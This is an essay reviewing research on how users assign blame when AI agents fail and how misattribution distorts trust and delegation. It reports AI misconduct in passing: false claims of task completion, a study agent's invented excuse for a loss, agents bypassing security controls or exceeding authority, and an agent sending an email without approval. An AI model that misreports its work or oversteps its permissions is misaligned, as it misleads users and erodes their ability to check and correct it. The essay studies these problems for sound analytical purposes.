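Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether models judge a failure more leniently when it is supposed to be their own. For *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026), they had GPT-5.1 write 200 cases in which either side could plausibly be at fault. In half of them, a person had given an agent a task. In the other half, one agent had planned a task and another had carried it out. Each model judged every case twice, once in the role of the agent and once as an outside reviewer. It had to choose between an internal cause, such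 as faulty reasoning, and an external one, such as vague instructions or a limit of the environment. The models chose an external cause in these shares of cases:

| Model | Person and agent: judging as the agent | Person and agent: judging as a reviewer | Two agents: judging as the agent | Two agents: judging as a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
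| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |

All four models chose outside causes more often when they played the agent. But when a person had given the task, the models still blamed the agent in most cases, and GPT-5.1 did so almost every time. Taking the blame may be no more accurate than making excuses. A user whose request was vague would hear that the agent had made a mistake, and might send the same request again.

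The cases were artificial, newer models may behave differently, and the models were only told that the failures they judged were their own. Li and colleagues also used cases with a known cause, in which one program had to answer a question from documents that another had retrieved. The answer was correct, wrong because of faulty reasoning, or impossible to get right because the documents lacked the necessary information. Three open models read the records and chose the right category for only 44% to 53% of the financial questions and 34% to 48% of the database questions.

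An agent can wrongly blame others without trying to protect itself. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents tried to trace a defect that had passed along a chain of companies. With three companies in the chain, GPT agents were right 13% of the time when the defect came from their own company and 44% when it came from another. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each agent's distance from the source of the defect. An agent right next to the source saw the defect arrive in its incoming material, so it blamed an earlier step. A booking agent that wrongly blames a website may likewise be misled by what it saw.

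### When a machine assigns the blame

Researchers first used robots to test how people react to such accounts. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot did badly and then blamed the participant, the team or itself. Participants reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and liked the one that blamed itself best.

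Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014), in *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction*, compared the same three targets of blame and concluded that assigning blame affects trust in the robot. Later papers disagree about how. Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp, in *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, report that blame lowered trust whatever its target, with no significant difference between the three. Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021), in *I think you are doing a bad job!*, cite the 2014 experiment as evidence that people trust a robot less when it blames them.

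In their own experiment, Van der Hoorn and colleagues varied whether the blame was correct. Sixty students each played a counting game with a humanoid robot called Pepper. The team always came sixth, and a screen showed whether the student or Pepper had scored worse. Pepper then blamed either itself or the student, correctly for half of the students and incorrectly for the rest.

Students who heard Pepper blame itself rated it friendlier and more trustworthy, and were more willing to work with it again. Whether the blame was correct had no significant overall effect on any measure, even though the scores were on the screen. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and little was at stake. Still, a user who sees no scores is even less likely to penalize an agent for blaming the wrong party.

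When Pepper blamed itself, the students didn't find it significantly more or less reliable. They adopted its answers slightly more often in a second round, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.068). So a booking agent that says "I'm sorry, I got this wrong" may seem more honest without making the user expect a better result next time.

An apology can preserve trust even if its explanation is false. In Buchholz and colleagues' experiment, 36 people played a puzzle game with an animated agent called Sam. The researchers had limited Sam to one awkward type of block and made the target score unreachable. After the loss, Sam either blamed the player angrily or apologized. In the apology, Sam accepted some responsibility but concealed the real reasons for the loss, falsely claiming that it had caught a virus and couldn't concentrate. The researchers conclude that combining blame with an apology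 lets people continue working with an agent without losing trust in it.

Experiments on apologies suggest that blaming an outside cause sometimes works better than self-blame. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, had 193 people make investment choices in a stock-market task with an agent that later apologized for an error. Trust recovered better when a human-like agent attributed the error to an internal cause and when a machine-like agent attributed it to an external one. *I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 150 people, in which trust fell less after an apology that gave an external cause. Such apologies restored trust most among people in the condition that presented ability as fixed.

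Weiner's idea of stability may explain the results. If an agent cannot improve, an internal fault will still be there next time, whereas a bad day on the market may not recur. The results don't contradict the robot experiments, because the outside cause in those was the participant, who could take offence at being blamed. Blaming the market doesn't carry that risk.

For a booking agent, the equivalent of blaming the market is blaming the website. Saying "The site was down" blames neither the user nor the agent, and few users will check whether it's true. If developers trained agents on users' ratings, such accounts could get high ratings whether or not they were true. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a similar pressure may explain false claims of completion, since agents may get lower ratings for admitting a gap than for hiding it, but they didn't test this. The trust experiments also predate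 today's agents, and none used tasks that participants had brought themselves.

### Why less blame can be less accurate

Two experiments with 911 people in total tested whether explaining an AI system's advice changes who gets the blame. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide from photographs which mushrooms were safe to eat, with help from an app. Participants then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that poisoned them. They rated how much each party was to blame on a scale from 1 to 7.

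In the first experiment, 202 of the 410 participants also saw visual explanations of the app's advice, which highlighted the important parts of each photograph and showed example images. They blamed the AI slightly less than the other participants did (3.72 versus 4.15). They also blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 versus 5.34), but that difference could be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 501 people, didn't replicate the effect. Leichtmann and colleagues split the explanations into separate versions and added a third, which labeled the features the app had detected. None of the three significantly changed how much people blamed the AI or themselves. Blame for the AI was unrelated to self-blame (a correlation of 0.01), so people weren't just moving a fixed amount of blame from one to the other. Those who thought they could have spotted the error blamed themselves somewhat more.

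Even if the first result is real, it doesn't show that explanations made people's judgments more accurate. The app gave the same wrong advice in both versions of the story, so it contributed equally to the poisoning. It might make sense to blame the user more if explanations gave them a better chance to catch the error, but participants never saw an explanation for the poisonous mushroom, so they couldn't know whether it would have helped. Similarly, people assigned blame differently when Kim and Hinds's robot explained its behavior, but the study didn't show that they assigned it correctly.

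Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 bookings fail, half because of the agent and half because of the site, and that users blame one or the other:

| What the agent reports | Agent blamed when at fault | Agent blamed when the site was at fault | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60 |
| Always blames the site | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 |
| Usually names the real cause | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90 |

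Both kinds of explanation reduce how often users blame the agent, from 70 cases to 50 with one kind and 30 with the other. The kind that reduces blame more also makes users' judgments worse, so a company that looked only at how often users blamed its agent would prefer the misleading explanation.

### What a user can check

Some parts of an agent's account are easier to verify than others. A user can compare "I searched 15 restaurants" with the trace, and "the site was down" with the site's status page. "I misunderstood what you meant by quiet" is harder to confirm, because it describes a reason rather than an event. The user could test it by running the task again with clearer wording, but this test has all the problems of any retry.

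Software can do some of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the trace, guided by their list of common false claims. It scored 93% on a measure that reflects both missed errors and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. This could save users time. In the sessions they studied, dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

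Developers can also make agents report tool failures before they write an explanation. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

The restaurant user can do something similar by asking for a screenshot of Friday's calendar instead of an explanation. If it shows a free table at the right time, the agent probably misread the page. If it shows an error message, the site is more likely to be at fault. But the screenshot has to come from the original attempt, because a table that is free now may have been booked when the agent looked.

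## How does blaming the wrong thing change trust and later delegation?

A failed task should lower a user's trust in an agent only to the extent that it reveals a lasting weakness in the agent. Trust here means the user's expectation that the agent will do a given kind of task properly. If the user blames the agent for an outage, trust falls too far and a good agent may go unused. If the user blames the website for the agent's own mistake, trust stays too high. Researchers have seldom observed either error directly.

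### What a failure should do to trust

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004) argue in *Trust Dynamics* that people have to decide what caused an outcome before they can update their trust. They reject the simpler view that every success raises trust and every failure lowers it. A failure can leave trust unchanged or even raise it. If the booking site crashes and the agent reports this at once, along with two quiet restaurants that take bookings by phone, the user still has no table but has good reason to think better of the agent.

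In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) divide the chance of success into a part that depends on whoever does the task and a part that depends on the conditions. Suppose two users have agents that book restaurant tables online. The first user's agent does its part properly 90% of the time, but the booking site is up only 60% of the time. For the second user, those figures are reversed. Both get a table 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), but the first should look for another site and the second for another agent. A user who remembers only that about half of their bookings failed can't tell which to replace.

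Multiplying the two parts assumes that they are independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone make that assumption in their formula, but they also point out that trusting someone's abilities includes trusting them to notice and react to outside problems. An outage can therefore reveal something about the agent by showing whether it tries again, looks elsewhere or gives up.

*Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness* (Falcone, Pezzulo and Castelfranchi, 2005) describes a simulation in which software agents chose whom to give tasks to. Some chose at random, and some went by past results alone. Others modeled each candidate's ability and motivation and the effect of the environment, and these had the advantage. But they needed information about all three, and a user whose booking failed usually has only the result.

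People seem to update their trust by interpreting events rather than simply counting them. *An Empirical Test of How Events Turn the Cognitive Gears of Trust* compared a model in which trust grows in increments with one in which an event changes trust through attention, attribution and judgment, and found more support for the second. If the second model holds for AI agents, a failure will affect a user's trust only if they notice it, and the effect will depend on what they think caused it.

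Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, propose that Weiner's three dimensions of a cause (locus, stability and controllability) explain when a person's trustworthiness needs repair and how that person can repair it. For an agent, locus determines whether a failure should count against it, and stability determines how much. An agent that cannot read a certain type of calendar should lose a lot of trust, but only for restaurants that use that type. Controllability matters less for predicting further failures, because an agent that can't help making a mistake will still repeat it.

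Experiments with people support the idea that the stability of a cause affects trust. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2021) reports two experiments in which an extensive apology made the cause of an offense seem less likely to recur. The victims then saw the offender as fairer and trusted them more. Compensation and structural change worked the same way.

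A structural change to an AI agent is more informative than an apology from it. The agent can apologize for misreading Friday and misread it again next week, whereas a developer who fixes how it reads calendars has removed the cause. A user who hears the apology but doesn't know whether the agent was fixed has little basis for judging whether the cause will last.

### The same ten failures, counted differently

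Imagine a user who has given an agent 20 bookings, of which 17 succeeded. The simplest estimate of the agent's reliability is 17 out of 20, or 0.85. Then ten bookings in a row fail, and the user has to decide how to count them:

| What the user believes about the ten failures | Calculation | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent caused all of them | 17 out of 30 | 0.57 |
| Each had a 39% chance of involving an agent error | 23.1 out of 30 | 0.77 |
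| They show nothing about the agent | 17 out of 20 | 0.85 |
| The agent did its part properly every time | 27 out of 30 | 0.90 |

The user who blames the agent and the user who excuses it have seen the same 30 results. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points only because they attribute the failures differently.

A user can easily reach the 0.90 estimate by mistake. It is right only if the user has evidence that the agent did its own work correctly, such as a trace showing that it found the right table and sent a correct request that the site rejected. If the site never loaded, the failures are not evidence of how well the agent reads calendars, so the user should drop them from the count and stay at 0.85.

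The 0.77 estimate uses the 39% from the invented booking figures, in which faults come and go independently. At those rates, ten failures in a row would happen less than once in 10,000 times. A single lasting cause is much more likely, such as a redesigned calendar that the agent cannot read or a site that has started to block agents. If so, the right estimate is near one end of the range, and 0.77 is wrong whichever cause it was, even if it looks like a sensible compromise to someone who doesn't know the cause.

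A lasting cause also affects how much the older bookings should count. If an update has ruined the agent's ability to read calendars, the 17 successes came from a version that no longer exists. Even 0.57 is then too high, because the current version has failed all ten times.

Further experience corrects some of these errors but not others. Suppose the user delegates only when the estimate is at least 0.70. An agent that was never at fault but has an estimate of 0.57 would need 14 successes in a row to reach that threshold, and it can't earn them because the user has stopped giving it bookings. A user who wrongly excuses a bad agent keeps delegating and sees more failures. If they correctly blame the agent for the new failures, nine more will bring the estimate from 0.90 to below 0.70. If they blame the site each time, the estimate never falls.

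Successes restore confidence when people see them. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot picking up an object and placing it somewhere. Most people first saw one of five types of failure, and everyone then saw two successful attempts. After each video, they bet money on the robot or on a coin toss. The successes restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure, without any apology or explanation. A success straight after a failure had the same effect as one with no failure before it.

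The bets are better evidence than a rating of trust because participants had money at stake. But participants kept watching the robot even when they had bet on the coin, whereas someone who stops using a booking agent doesn't see how it would have done on the next ten dinners. Recovery may also take longer outside the laboratory. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several earlier studies in which failures of automated systems changed people's trust more than successes did. If a failure affects trust more than a success, a wrongly blamed agent would need more than 14 successes to get back to 0.70.

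### What each mistake costs

What a wrong judgment costs depends on what the user does next. The table gives plausible examples for the booking:

| True cause | What the user blames | Likely next step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the calendar | The instructions | Rewrites a request that was already clear | The agent can misread the calendar again |
| The agent misread the calendar | The site | Sends the same request again later | The same mistake, with trust still too high |
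| "Quiet" was too vague | The agent | Switches to another agent | The new agent has to guess too |
| "Quiet" was too vague | The site | Tries a different site | Another search that finds nothing |
| The site was down | The agent | Stops delegating bookings | Loses a good agent and does the work by hand |
| The site was down | The instructions | Drops the word "quiet" | Eats somewhere noisy for no reason |

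Several of these mistakes can appear to fix the problem. If the user drops "quiet" from the request and the booking site comes back up an hour later, the booking succeeds, and the user wrongly concludes that the agent can't handle requests for quiet restaurants. They then trust the agent less with that kind of task and have little reason to test it again.

Castelfranchi and Falcone list the problems caused by trusting too much and too little. People who trust too much delegate to incompetent parties, check too little and leave open choices that the other party can't handle. People who trust too little miss good opportunities, spend too long checking and specify the task so closely that the other party can't use its own judgment. Such close specification can follow from blaming the request as well as from blaming the agent. A user who adds a rule after every failure may end up telling the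 agent to consider only four named restaurants, so it ignores a suitable one around the corner.

Distrust can also create the failures that seem to justify it. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that relying on someone can change how well they perform, for better or worse. For example, a user who wrongly blames a booking agent might withdraw its access to their calendar, which holds the office address. The agent then searches around the wrong office, fails more often and looks as unreliable as the user thought. The new failures come from the environment, but the user created the obstacle by misattributing the earlier failure.

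However, a wrong estimate doesn't always change what the user should do. Suppose the site is working again, asking the agent takes two minutes and phoning restaurants takes 15. If the agent fails, the user has to phone anyway. Delegating then takes an average of 8.5 minutes at a reliability of 0.57 and 3.5 minutes at 0.90. Both are shorter than the 15 minutes of phoning, so the misattribution doesn't change the decision to delegate.

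Misattribution does most harm where a failure is serious enough to make delegation a close decision. Suppose a failure means arriving to find a table booked for the wrong day and losing an hour. Delegating then takes an average of 28 minutes if the agent's success rate is 0.57 and eight minutes if it is 0.90. A user who believes the lower rate should phone the restaurant instead, and one who believes the higher rate should delegate.

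Castelfranchi and Falcone add that some people won't accept some kinds of damage, however unlikely. An agent that once sent a private message to a client by mistake may permanently lose permission to send messages. Evidence that a faulty address book was to blame might not restore that permission, because the user has learned how bad the damage can be as well as how likely it is.

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, a user should stop gathering evidence about the cause of a failure once the effort outweighs what the evidence adds to the decision. Reading a long trace is a waste of time if the user would delegate the next booking anyway. Reading it makes more sense before giving up an agent that handles several tasks a day, or before letting an agent pay nonrefundable deposits after an unexplained failure.

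### Fixing the wrong part of the plan

No study of delegated tasks appears to have compared users' blame with a known true cause and then tracked what they delegated next. The closest studies each cover part of that sequence. Violette and colleagues observed what people bet on after a failure, but it was clear that the robot had failed. In van der Hoorn and colleagues' counting game, the true cause was known, but the robot assigned the blame.

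Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what people change after a bad result. They analyzed data from 26 video game players, who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Each side had an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide and could ignore both.

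Players scored highest when they sent their defensive aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. The timing of the attack mattered less, so a player who lost after following both advisers had the most to gain by overruling the defense adviser.

Players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game. They kept their timing more often after a good game, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). The attack adviser recommended attacking early, so those who switched were turning away from the adviser whose advice mattered less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong thing for their losses, partly because the result came only after a chain of connected decisions.

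A user searching for a restaurant could make a similar mistake. If a search for a quiet table at eight finds nothing, they might change the time to seven, because the time is the first thing that comes to mind, and keep the word "quiet", which had ruled out every restaurant.

Parakh and Feigh's evidence for misattribution is weaker than their conclusion suggests. They inferred blame from what players did. They also asked players after each game how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had made a completely incorrect suggestion, but didn't analyze the answers. A player might have known that the defense was at fault but changed the attack because it seemed easier to change.

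The main comparison is also limited to pairs of games in which the player kept the same overall defensive strategy, so it leaves out everyone who corrected the defense. A second comparison, which allowed some changes in defense, gave a similar result. But in another part of the analysis, players who had followed the defense adviser's timing changed strategy more often after bad games than the most cautious players did. Some players were evidently trying to fix the defense, even if many didn't reach the best timing.

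Loss aversion is another explanation. Attacking late keeps aircraft in reserve, which is a natural precaution for someone who has just lost. Players also adopted more defensive strategies overall after heavy losses (p = 0.043), though not after mild ones. People can become more cautious after a loss without any view of what caused it. Parakh and Feigh identified the best timing from the scores in these games, not from a proof, so the other changes count as errors only by that standard.

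The AI systems only gave advice, and the player made every decision. A player could watch the aircraft and both sides' scores throughout the game. The restaurant user sees less, which should make the cause of a failure harder to find. But they have only one agent to judge, unless they know it contains several parts.

Parakh and Feigh also cite research by Brailsford and colleagues, in which people tended to divide responsibility for good outcomes but to hold a single party, sometimes the AI and sometimes the human, responsible for bad ones. If users treat failed bookings this way, they will avoid compromises like 0.77 and choose an estimate at one end of the range. That works well if they blame the right party, but it distorts their estimate the most if they blame the wrong one.

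### What frequent users do after a failure

Mittal and colleagues offer the best evidence on what people do after an agent disappoints them. They collected 6,623 separate accounts of failure from Reddit and sorted them into 23 types. The most common were agents continuing to run without making progress (15.4%) and agents ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%). These shares of complaints did not match how often the 73 experienced users in the survey had met each type of failure.

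Each of those 73 users read five short scenarios about different types of failure, which gave 365 sets of answers. For each scenario, they said whether they had experienced that type of failure, how likely they would be to delegate again after it, what they would do immediately and what they would change in the longer term.

The most common longer-term change was to the instructions, at 36%. Other changes depended more on the type of failure and often suited it. Users proposed restricting an agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and checking the results themselves when it had misreported its work.

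The 36% doesn't show that users blamed their own request. Some failures came from agents that ignored a clear instruction, and a user can blame the agent for that and still write a firmer instruction, since the instruction is what they can change. As with the players who changed their attack, how people respond to a failure is only a rough guide to what they blame for it.

One participant's agent made changes beyond the fix it was asked for. The participant discarded all of its changes and made the fix by hand. Afterwards, they spelled out the scope of each task and reviewed every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. They still called the failure only slightly serious and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again.

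The participant still used the agent but no longer trusted its reports, and each task now took more of their time. A yes-or-no question about delegation would miss most of that change. The Reddit user who complained of having to watch most of an agent's actions added that the process took several times longer than doing the work alone. Delegation has then lost its purpose, even though the user hasn't formally given it up. If the user blamed the wrong cause, they might also be checking the wrong part of the work.

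Experience seemed to make people more tolerant of failures. Participants who had experienced a type of failure were about 0.9 points more willing, on a five-point scale, to delegate again than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They also rated it as less serious and easier to notice. Mittal and colleagues compare this with research on risky choices, where people give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. They also suggest that people who have dealt with a failure know practical ways to handle it. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose new permissions, while those with experience tended to propose rewording and checking.

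A less encouraging explanation is that the sample probably left out people who had given up on agents after a bad failure. Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, who rated their own frequency of use at an average of 4.73 out of 5. Willingness to delegate again among people who kept using agents after a failure does not show that failures make people more willing to delegate. The experienced group may also have been thinking of milder cases than the written scenarios described.

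Both explanations fit the data. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from before a failure until after it, including those who stop. The result shows that many frequent users carry on after failures, but not that failures do little harm to trust.

Mittal and colleagues also excluded outages and tasks beyond the agent's ability from their survey. Users are likely to confuse these two kinds of failure, so the survey leaves out much of what causes misattribution. Because nobody established what caused the failures that participants remembered, we cannot tell which of their remedies fitted the true cause.

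Before they saw any scenarios, participants tried to recall a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific case that counted. Thirteen of the 16 people who later read about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, but no one had mentioned it unprompted. Real users remember a few vivid failures and have a vague sense of the rest, rather than a tally like 17 out of 20, so a single failure blamed on the wrong cause could shape their trust for a long time.

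Willingness to delegate also depended on the type of failure. It was lowest, averaging 2.14 out of 5, when the agent had bypassed a security control, though only five of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it. Deliberately working around a restriction seems to reveal something lasting about how an agent behaves. If a faulty setting had let the agent through by accident, the user would have less reason to distrust it, but the result could look exactly the same.

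### Losing trust when the task succeeds

Users can also lose trust in an agent that has done what they asked. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files and send messages. The students had it find a tuition deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule and identify the final version of an assignment. All the documents were invented, and the email went to a test account.

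Trust in the agent averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 on four of the tasks but 3.10 on the email. Students' wish for the agent to ask before acting was strongest on the email, at 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 on the others. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, though many thought the email itself was good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret".

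But the students' task was to have the email sent. One admitted having told the agent to send it but still thought there should be "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. If the instructions authorized sending the email, it is debatable whether the agent exceeded them. One could blame the request for not asking for a draft, OpenClaw for not requiring approval before it sends anything, or the agent for not showing the student an email to a professor first, as a sensible assistant would. Whichever was at fault, the students' trust in the agent fell.

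The student's complaint is still reasonable. People who ask an assistant to "write to the professor and send it" may expect to see the text before it goes out, and an email can't be recalled. Instructions that don't make clear whether the agent should check first can reduce trust in the agent even when the result is acceptable, as it was here.

Authorization may not explain the whole drop. The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five results, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more for the others, so some may have trusted the agent less because they thought it had written a worse email. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so the surprise of first seeing the agent act by itself may have added to the effect. The gap in the wish for approval is probably too large for these explanations to account for all of it.

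Pochampally and colleagues think the email stood out because other people could see it and nobody could undo it. Choosing the final version of an assignment had higher stakes, but the student could check the agent's choice before submitting anything. The two tasks differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge, so the study can't show which difference mattered. If the agent had shown the student the email before sending it, the student might have trusted it as much as on the other tasks.

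The students lost trust in the agent for one kind of action. They wanted to approve every email but were content to let it search their files. Afterwards, none of them refused to use it again. Nine said they would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. They gave these answers at the end of a 45-minute session, and the researchers didn't follow what they later did. Still, the answers suggest that a user's trust in a booking agent could fall sharply for paying deposits and hardly at all for finding restaurants.

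A wrong judgment about blame does less damage if the user stops trusting the agent only for the kind of task that went wrong. An agent that pays a $200 deposit without asking can still find a quiet restaurant as well as before. A user who drops the agent altogether also loses its help with searching, and the next agent may also pay without asking. Requiring approval for payments would address the complaint directly, and 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews before the agent acts.
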